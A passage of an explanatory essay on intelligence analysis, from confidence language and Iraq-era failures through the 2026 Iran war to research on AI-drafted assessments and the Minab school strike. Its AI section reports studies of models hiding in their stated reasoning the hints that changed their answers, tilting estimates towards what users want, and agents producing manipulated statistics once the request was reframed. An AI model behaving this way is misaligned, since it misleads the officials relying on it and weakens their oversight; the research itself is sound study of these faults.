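Analysts in both countries also rate their confidence in a likelihood estimate as high, moderate or low, depending on how good the grounds for it are. Someone about to toss an ordinary coin can give heads a 50% chance with high confidence. Someone who knows nothing about two boxers might also give each a 50% chance, but with low confidence, because a single fact about either could change the estimate. On Iraq, a careful analyst might have written, "Iraq is likely to have some old mustard shells. Our confidence is low because we have little recent evidence." ICD 203 does not let analysts put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same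 sentence, because readers had confused them.

Agencies defined confidence differently and seemed to choose "moderate" by default, according to a paper written at the National Intelligence University in 2019 and released in 2024. The paper also argues that ratings of likelihood and confidence cannot be fully separated, since it makes little sense to write that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow but that confidence in this judgement is low. The October 2002 estimate also gave confidence levels but did not explain them, so the labels alone would not have prevented its errors.

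### How often analysts are right

Intelligence agencies seldom measure the accuracy of their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, could do this for one Canadian government unit because its analysts had given numerical probabilities in internal drafts. Between March 2005 and December 2011, 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. Most of these forecasts had a numerical probability. Two experts from outside the unit determined what had happened. Mandel and Barnes dropped forecasts with unclear outcomes and a few others, which left 1,514.

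About 94% of these forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The researchers also calculated the Brier score, a standard measure of how close probabilities come to events:

**Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²**

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. The Canadian analysts averaged 0.074. Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to how often such events happened overall, would have scored 0.240.

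The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, whereas the October estimate was overconfident. Their forecasts matched events much better when the researchers treated 75% as 90% and 90% as certain. They were most cautious on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. They also used a nine-point scale well, which is some evidence against the claim in a Cipher Brief opinion article that the seven American probability ranges are too fine and should be reduced to four.

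In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the same researchers translated analysts' words into numbers. They could use 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts they had. The forecasts were again very accurate but underconfident, and the results did not seem to depend on easy topics.

These results are impressive, but they provide little evidence about a case like Iraq. The first study covered future events whose outcomes soon became known. A judgement that a dictator is hiding weapons concerns the present, and it may be impossible to check for years. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers also had no clear verdict, because the forecast was too vague or the events too mixed. The scores barely changed when the researchers put these back in as partial or unknown outcomes.

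Evidence on American analysts is more mixed. Miller (2021) examined nearly 200 assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether other countries intended to build nuclear weapons, and found that almost 80% of the testable ones were correct. They were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to learning from early failures. A 2018 study by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that a more recent set of 99 forecasts was poorly calibrated. But the reports did not always give probabilities, so readers had to estimate what they implied. The commentary *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* objects that these estimates closely tracked the readers' own opinions.

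The people who read assessments may need more help than those who write them. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 officers and civilian officials at four military colleges. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time. Nearly all (96%) would have done better if they had been less certain about everything. They were especially prone to believing false statements, which was also the mistake over Iraq.

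Friedman measured quick survey answers, whereas managers, and often colleagues, had reviewed the Canadian forecasts. So the contrast may show the value of review more than any difference between analysts and their readers. Still, two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence, and any minister would have time for training that short.

None of these studies compares analysis before and after the reforms, so they cannot show that the reforms worked. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that agencies adopted many of their methods untested because respected insiders endorsed them, and that some of these methods could be making analysis worse.

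### "She's wrong"

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. The agencies had long held this view, although Iran was producing enriched uranium that it could use in a bomb. In June Trump said of this assessment, "She's wrong," according to Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026).

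On 22 June American forces bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump announced that they had "obliterated" the programme. Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative* describes a leaked DIA report which estimated that the strikes had set Iran back by only a few months. Analysts had written the report within a day of the attack and marked it "low confidence". The White House called it "flat-out wrong". John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, cited new intelligence that several key facilities would take years to rebuild. Both assessments could be correct, because Iran might not need to rebuild all its facilities to make a weapon.

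The DIA's analysts had stated their uncertainty as the reforms required, but Trump's administration still removed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* (2026), by Dan Lomas and Matthew Savill, says he was apparently removed more because the report contradicted the president than because it leaked.

Analysts had already come under pressure that spring on another subject. A National Intelligence Council assessment had contradicted Trump's legal grounds for deporting alleged members of a Venezuelan gang. Joe Kent, then Gabbard's chief of staff, asked for "some rewriting" so that nobody could use it against her or Trump. The assessment still contradicted the president, and in May Gabbard dismissed two of the council's senior officials. This pressure was more direct than any the Senate committee found over Iraq's weapons. Under ICD 203, analysts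 can complain about such pressure to an ombudsman, who is supposed to act independently but works in Gabbard's office.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, killing Khamenei in the first strikes. Trump said the next day that the attack was necessary to remove an "imminent nuclear threat".

Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from leaks. Weeks before the war, the CIA reportedly judged that hardliners from Iran's Revolutionary Guards might replace Khamenei if he died. According to Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* (2026), Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, came to Washington in early February and argued that a quick campaign could break Iran's forces and perhaps its government. Ratcliffe reportedly called the idea of regime change "farcical", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly dismissed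 it in ruder terms. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the military risks without recommending a course.

Kent, who by then ran the National Counterterrorism Center, published a resignation letter on 17 March telling Trump that Iran had "posed no imminent threat". Kent had once asked analysts to protect the president, but now accused him of going to war on a false claim. He also said that Israel had goaded Trump into the war.

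Gabbard and Ratcliffe testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee the next day. In her written statement, Gabbard said that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment plants since the strikes of June 2025. She left this out when she spoke, and said that Iran had been "trying to recover" from severe damage. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat, accused her of omitting what contradicted the president. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gabbard tells senators Iranian regime is degraded but still intact* (2026) reports that she explained the omission by saying time was running short, and later acknowledged that the written version reflected the agencies' assessment.

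When asked whether Iran had been an imminent nuclear threat, she replied that only the president could determine what was imminent. She was partly right, because deciding whether a danger justifies war is the president's job. But intelligence agencies exist to answer factual questions such as whether Iran was building a bomb and how soon it could finish one. Ratcliffe, by contrast, told the same hearing that Iran had "posed an immediate threat at this time".

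### The administration's defence

Ratcliffe rejected Kent's account and said that any fair-minded assessment would find Iran a threat, pointing to Iranian plans to hit American interests in the region. Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, called the threat "grave and growing", citing Iran's missiles and its support for terrorism. These arguments about Iran's capabilities and past conduct are serious and may have been a reason for war, but they do not show that an attack was close. Roll Call reports that senators from both parties had heard no evidence that one was.

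Rubio had a better argument about timing. He said that Israel had already decided to strike, and that Trump chose to join in rather than wait for Iran to retaliate against American troops. If that is correct, the troops were in immediate danger. But the danger would have come from an ally's decision, which Trump could have tried to change, and not from an Iranian bomb.

Trump's defenders could also point out that the agencies were confident and wrong about Iraq in 2002, and that the inquiries wanted leaders to ask harder questions. A president is therefore not necessarily at fault for disagreeing with his analysts, but he needs a reason, such as better evidence or a flaw in their argument. Neither Trump's remark in June 2025 nor the testimony in March 2026 included one on the nuclear question.

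Ratcliffe called the prewar intelligence "flawless". He meant to defend his agency, but the claim makes it harder for the president to fault the agencies. Both he and Gabbard said the agencies had expected Iran to use the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes, as leverage, but neither would say what they had told Trump about it. If the warnings reached him, he cannot blame poor intelligence for what happened to oil supplies.

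### Wrong analysts, then ignored ones

Analysts were wrong about Iraq, and leaders made the analysts' judgements sound more certain than they were. Critics say that analysts were largely right about Iran and that the president set their work aside. Just Security calls this "permission capture", meaning that a leader receives accurate warnings but instead follows advisers or allies who tell him he can act. Lomas and Savill similarly contrast the agencies' success in finding targets with their small influence on the decision to fight.

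The critics' case is strongest on the Iranian government, which was still in power when RUSI published their article during a ceasefire. Their case on nuclear weapons is harder to test. Searchers could look for stockpiles after the invasion of Iraq, but the American judgement on Iran was about what Khamenei had decided, and he is dead. The leaks may also give a flattering picture, because officials who warned against a war have good reason to tell reporters, while those who expected a quick victory do not.

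Even so, better tradecraft could not have solved the problem the critics describe. ICD 203 forbids analysts to shape their work to suit a policy, but it applies only to the intelligence agencies. A president does not have to read their assessment, answer it or explain why he prefers another government's view. By 2026, though, outsiders could see the disagreement sooner. The Senate committee's comparison of officials' statements on Iraq did not appear until 2008, but Warner could compare Gabbard's two versions while she was still in the room because one was already public.

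That depended on what Gabbard had chosen to write down. In 2025 Just Security called for a bipartisan review of the June strikes, smaller than the commissions on Iraq and Afghanistan, and for a board outside Gabbard's office to hear analysts' complaints. Its 2026 article proposes giving Congress a standard record whenever a president uses force, setting out what the agencies had judged beforehand, how confident they were, who dissented and what the plan assumed. Congress could then check later claims of success against that record. A president could still ignore the warnings, but would find it harder to deny having received them.

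## How AI analysis resembles an intelligence assessment, and how it differs

The new rules that governments wrote after the Iraq war were meant for human analysts. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the CIA first used AI to generate an intelligence report in 2025, according to an April 2026 speech by its deputy director, Michael Ellis. An official who receives such a report is often no better able to check it than Blair was to check the JIC's sources. Researchers have now run experiments on most of the steps where the Iraq assessments went wrong, and AI analysis resembles those assessments more closely at some steps than at others.

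### How the agencies use AI

The newest of these tools use large language models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and generate answers to users' requests. Ellis said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. The agency plans to build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software to flag trends, draft key judgements and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. He promised that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but that is hard to reconcile with having it draft key judgements, the part of the October 2002 estimate that omitted its qualifications. He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

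Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the CIA and SIS were already using AI in 2024. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wants AI to help its analysts search their data, and that its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go much faster. A tool that finds documents carries less risk than one that writes judgements, because analysts can read the documents for themselves, although they won't see any that the tool missed.

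John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, has said the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach to AI because none exists. "We have to be aggressive," he said (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). He is right that delay has drawbacks, but the faster the agency adopts AI, the more important it is to know which errors to expect.

In *AI and Expertise*, written for the CIA's journal, a counterintelligence analyst who uses the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as leaders delegating their "senses and sense-making" to people who can observe what they cannot. An analyst who hands part of this work to a model delegates it again, which puts the minister one step further from it. The analyst may then know as little about the model's reasoning as a minister knows about an informant.

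### Reasons given

British and American intelligence analysts now have to show how their judgements follow from the evidence. Many AI models appear to do this without being asked, because developers train them to write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The working helps a checker only if it includes what determined the answer.

Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation.

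The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another AI model, acting as judge, found that the models acknowledged the hint in their working in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged the hint only 53.9% of the time when the professor's view had changed their answer, and 35.5% of the time when the supposed earlier answer had changed it.

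The final answers, which are the part a busy official would read, were much less informative. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the workings but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Readers of the October estimate's summary similarly missed doubts that were in the main text.

These rates depend heavily on the method. A 2025 experiment found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

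Multiple-choice tests may also make a model's stated reasoning look less faithful than it would in real analysis. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. A model can copy a professor's choice without working anything out, but it can hardly reconcile fifty conflicting reports without reasoning through them. However, the same review cites evidence that models often keep writing out reasoning long after their answer is fixed.

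Human analysts' papers could mislead in a similar way. Readers in 2002 might have thought that the claim about new chemical production rested on seven intelligence reports, when analysts had relied mainly on a tanker truck. But Senate investigators could ask the analysts what they had relied on and check their answers against the files. When a model is questioned afterwards, it only generates another explanation, which may be no more faithful than the first.

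### Agreement between models

Several American agencies that agreed about the aluminium tubes had borrowed from one another, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. AI models can share errors without using each other's output, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 pairs of sentences and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. A standard formula converts the correlation between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

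**effective votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)**

Nine models would count as nine votes if their errors were unrelated, and as one if their errors were identical. The measured correlation was 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Majority voting was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about two-thirds for each model alone, so unanimity was still useful evidence. But nine independent voters of that quality would almost never have been wrong together. Human annotators also shared errors, but much less, and were equivalent to 5.79 independent votes on the same questions.

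Newer models fail together too. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of them got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong, or 5.2%. A calculation that allowed for the correlation between each pair of models predicted only 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

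On the other problems, at least one model was right, but a user has to know which one. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote would also have discarded INR's correct dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme.

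Ellis said the CIA wants to buy from several AI companies so that no single company can constrain its work. That is sensible protection against losing a supplier, but it does less to protect against shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models that judged the same claims. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is:

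**shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

Suppose two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, they would both accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, they both accept 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the shared error rate to 8.2%, but keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15% lowers it further, to 6.8%.

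Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice, using statistical tools to read a model's verdict from its internal activity. With one tool, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, shared error rose slightly. An agency seeking a second opinion should therefore care more about the second model's accuracy than about who made it.

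### Confidence

A user usually sees one answer from one run, which may not show how reliable the model is. Asking the same question several times can reveal an unstable answer, but a stable answer may still be false. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined science questions that both GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude got wrong. When a GPT model and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, they also tended to repeat it from run to run. The sample had only 46 questions, but all four models got six of them wrong.

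When the outcomes of forecasts are known, researchers can test directly whether events a model rates as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three overestimated the probability of events, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, compared with 0.084 for the site's human forecasters.

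These models were old by the end of 2026, and newer ones may do much better. But Gorbett and colleagues also found that models' written answers leaned towards "yes", so officials who ask whether a country has restarted a weapons programme should also ask whether it has not.

The Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied erred in a different way, by being too cautious. Anyone who reads "likely" in an AI analysis needs to know that model's record on similar questions, because the British and American scales define the word but cannot make the probability accurate.

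### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy, AI researchers' term for a model's tendency to go along with its user's views or wishes, looks a lot like politicisation. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tested 14 models on invented data about prices at 50 hospitals, some of which had merged. The researchers had built in an average price rise of about 4.2% by the end of the period. They gave every model three versions of the request: one to "determine the effect" of mergers, one stating that the user wanted to show that prices had risen, and one stating that the user wanted to show that they had not. They ran most combinations of model and wording 30 times, and disguised the hospitals as shops in a second version of the data.

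The strongest models' answers shifted toward what the user wanted. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate when the request was neutral, but their estimates shrank sharply when the user wanted to find no rise. An agency that picks its model by accuracy on neutral tests could end up with one whose answers change easily to suit the user.

Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful analyst could present the findings kindly without changing the estimate. They are answering the possible objection that "I want to show" is a request for advocacy, and that the models simply did as they were told. The British dossier blurred this same distinction between assessment and advocacy.

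The wording can also make a model too critical. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a language model summaries of four invented studies and asked for four kinds of report. The table shows how often the model reached the wrong conclusion in 30 runs of each combination of study and report type.

| What the study showed | Neutral request | Asked for honesty | Told to look for support | Told to look for flaws |
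|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, from a large study | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Nothing clear, from a small study | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The 97% should worry anyone who wants to use AI as a red team. A model told to attack a finding questioned a real effect almost every time, so its doubts were weak evidence about whether the finding was true. The 100% arose because the model, when told to look for support, mostly declined to claim an effect but then treated the small study as good evidence that there was none.

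Balani and Panda also describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two AI agents refused direct requests to produce statistically significant results, calling this scientific misconduct. When the researchers presented the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents complied. Officials can likewise get the answer they want without openly asking anyone to distort the evidence.

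It is less clear whether the problem is getting worse. Allen and Peterson found that newer models tended to be more sycophantic, but *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no trend over time in advice to people facing a choice. Every model in that comparison, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, gave more considerations for the person's first inclination than against it.

Human analysts yield to pressure for reasons that a model lacks, such as a career to protect. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (July 2026) argued that firings and withdrawn security clearances were leading American analysts to keep quiet. One experiment suggests that a model may slant its analysis even without an audience to please.

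In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added false claims to questions that two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) had answered correctly. The models often adopted a claim when the user made it, and did so about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer. They followed a claim far more often when it seemed to come from an expert or another credible source. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models treat the user's opinion as evidence and give it too much weight.

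Human analysts need protection from bosses who dislike their conclusions. If that is right, it may help a model more to leave the boss's opinion out of the request, which is impossible with human analysts because they can learn it from the news. The finding also points to a problem more like Curveball than politicisation, since a false report with a reassuring label could mislead a model more than a minister's opinion would.

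Making a model more stubborn is only a partial solution. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions only 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also followed credible sources much less often, even when they were right. Instructions can overcorrect too. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in long conversations. When told to put accuracy first, all eight became less sycophantic but failed more often by being cold or paternalistic. For GPT-6 Astra, such failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%.

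### Deference to AI advice

These faults would matter little if officials treated AI analysis sceptically. Some researchers fear automation bias, which Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* defines as over-relying on an automated system even when the evidence contradicts it. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice because it comes from a machine.

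In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did a simulated military identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. Participants who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, while those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it. Over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If officials behave the same way, a short introduction to AI could make some of them more likely to trust it too much.

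In May 2025, researchers gave a similar task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with members of the public of similar age and education. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggested training could reduce automation bias, but the cadets' training was probably not typical of the military.

A study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel found the opposite problem. In two experiments with a replica of a real AI system for choosing military targets, participants tended to distrust the system's advice, especially when an attack could cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Adding explanations reduced this distrust. That is good if the explanations are accurate, but Young's results show that a model's stated reasons can omit what changed its answer.

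These experiments concern quick decisions about targets. A minister reading a polished ten-page paper may not know which parts a model wrote, so a general distrust of algorithms may not help. An AI draft will also gain authority from the intelligence agency that issues it, as the dossier did from the JIC.

### What an AI system allows that an informant does not

Officials could not ask the JIC to forget the "new source on trial" and write its September judgements again. With an AI system, they can remove one informant's reports, reverse the user's stated preference or tell the model to assume that the weapons no longer exist, then see how the assessment changes. Allen and Peterson's experiment is essentially this test. If an AI system no longer concluded that Iraq had mobile laboratories after someone removed Curveball's reports, readers would learn how much the assessment had depended on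 him, whatever the model had written about its sources.

Gorbett and colleagues propose another check that works even when nobody knows the right answer. The user asks separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After correcting for the tendency to answer "yes", the researchers found that the check exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers, depending on the data. The check cannot catch a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

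An agency can also test a model on hundreds of past cases far faster than it can build up a human analyst's record. But the model's training data may include the outcomes of those cases. Spiro suspected this for the 27.1% of forecasting questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the models' Brier scores worsened to between 0.212 and 0.248, hardly better than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always answering 50%. That probably overstates how much the models relied on known outcomes, because excluding those questions also removes some that they forecast well without knowing the answer.

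Iraq would be a particularly bad test, since current models were almost certainly trained on text reporting that searchers found no stockpiles. Invented cases and events after the model's training ended avoid this problem, but neither is quite like a secret weapons programme.

Finally, an office can keep a complete record of what goes into an AI model and what comes out, though the record won't necessarily show why the model gave its answer. Young saved the question, hint, working and answer for each of 41,832 runs, whereas Downing Street took minutes at only a few of its daily meetings. The office also has to record the exact model version, because a company can change a model without changing its name. Young suspects that this is one reason for the different results on DeepSeek-R1.

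The people who hold the log may not be those who understand the model best. Defense One (2026) reported in March that Anthropic could not know how the American military was using its tools, and learned only afterwards that the military had used them to help plan an operation on 3 January. One company official worried most that nobody there had validated the model for compiling target lists. Governments have good reasons to keep such uses secret, but secrecy also kept Brian Jones's experts from seeing the report they were best placed to judge.

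### Where AI is harder to hold in check

A model loses nothing when it is wrong, and no committee can call it to account. People who expect to defend a judgement by name have a reason to check it, although penalties worked poorly for the analysts of 2002, few of whom faced any, and fear of punishment can make analysts keep quiet as well as take care. With AI, the people who build, choose and use the model must be the ones with a reason to check its judgements.

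A more serious difference is that a model may come to know more than anyone available to check it. In 2001 the Department of Energy had centrifuge experts who could see what was wrong with the CIA's argument about the tubes. If a model understood centrifuges better than any of them, they might not be able to tell a brilliant argument from a subtly mistaken one. Other models can give only limited help in checking it. Kohli cites a 2025 result by Dorner and colleagues showing that when a judge model is no more capable than the model it evaluates, its verdicts can at best halve the human-verified data an evaluator needs, even after correction for bias.

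People can check parts of an argument even if they could not have written it. Energy Department analysts learned how thick the walls of Gernot Zippe's centrifuge were by asking Zippe, and an inspector can check a suspected factory without having to understand the reasoning that led there. Judgements about a foreign leader's intentions are the hardest to check because there are few such tests for them.

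One faulty model can also mislead many offices at once. Curveball's claims reached several agencies, but INR rejected the nuclear case, and Canadian analysts read shared intelligence more cautiously than their allies. Those dissents were possible because different people analyzed the intelligence. If INR, the CIA and the Canadians had all relied on the same model, they might have received the same mistake in different words, and each would have taken the others' agreement as confirmation.

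There is little evidence yet that AI is making expert judgement more uniform. Spiro studied 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Human forecasts moved towards the models' later predictions, but no more than expected from people learning the truth. The test was too weak to detect a small effect, and skilled forecasters may be less likely than busy officials to copy a model.

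One advantage of sharing a model is that once somebody finds a fault, the developer can correct it for every user. In 2002, by contrast, analysts kept using an informant's report after the DIA issued a notice that he was a fabricator. But correcting a model does not correct the papers that the old version helped to write, and agencies can recall those only if they recorded which model and version contributed to each one.

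## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during classes. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base that American forces were attacking with the help of Maven, an AI-supported system. Officials disagree about how much AI contributed to the mistake, and the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

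The research group Bellingcat identified a US Tomahawk missile in video footage, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). On 11 March The New York Times (2026), citing officials and others familiar with the preliminary findings, reported that military investigators also held the United States responsible.

The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded, and a UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, and many early reports used an Iranian official figure of at least 175. The prosecutor's count is probably more reliable because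 it is later and identifies the victims.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once belonged to the base. Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* reports that it seems to have been walled off from the base and turned into a school some time between 2013 and 2016. But the DIA still listed it as part of the base. Two sources told CNN in March that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from the DIA's outdated information (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*).

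A former senior defence official explained to Lowell how an entry can become so old. Specialist analysts designate a building as a possible target years in advance, with several layers of oversight. After that, the entry may go unreviewed until commanders are considering a strike.

In September 2026 Bloomberg published a more detailed account, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary in a partisan newsletter, relays its main findings. A satellite image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst spotted the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database, so the correction never reached the people who relied on the entry.

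Three sources told CNN that senior officers also received messages warning that the intelligence was old and had to be re-verified, but went ahead anyway. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that, according to two of the sources, the officers went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The alerts were part of the Pentagon's software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

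If the sources are right, this was the most serious failure, because the commanders chose to disregard a warning, while the analysts who let the entry go out of date may never have thought about it. It matters a great deal whether the commanders saw an alert about this building or a general one about a database with thousands of entries, but CNN's account does not make that clear.

Reviewers also normally do a final check of each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks wrong, they can ask for image-analysis software to compare old and new satellite pictures, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. Bloomberg reported that CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one under orders from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

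### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System combines intelligence and lets military staff plan strikes in a single program. It grew out of Project Maven, which Google designed in the 2010s to help analysts search huge quantities of video. Google withdrew in 2018 after employees objected to working for the Pentagon, and the software company Palantir took over, according to Defense One.

Maven now takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose findings GZERO Media (2026) summarises. The system can suggest targets, rank them and help choose weapons. Anthropic's language model Claude is one component. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude's job as scanning and summarising documents, but Lowell reports that planners can also use it to help generate target lists from the database.

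Maven has made planning much faster. Manson says it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

Checking the targets has not necessarily become faster. If a reviewer needs an hour to compare one site with recent satellite images and public records, a thousand sites would take about 40 people three eight-hour days. The Pentagon has enough analysts to do that, but according to Bloomberg, the order for an extensive assault came only in the last days of February. The list also contained thousands of possible targets, and Lowell could not establish whether anyone had verified them all.

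### Humans or AI?

Albergotti's report, published by Semafor on 18 March, relied mostly on unnamed former military officials and people familiar with the bombing. They blamed the people who had compiled the target list. The base was a fixed target that analysts had probably selected long before the war, whereas the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error and might have prevented it, since a simple internet search would have found the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

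Six months later, Bloomberg's sources named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike goes well beyond what those sources said. Maven had cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

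Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But if Maven drew on a database that listed the building as military, its recommendation only repeated the analysts' error.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Semafor's sources explained where the false information came from, and Bloomberg's explained why nobody caught it. Bloomberg's sources probably knew more, because the investigator did not submit his findings until April. But officials whose agencies made mistakes have an interest in shifting some of the blame to software, and readers cannot tell which agencies the sources worked for.

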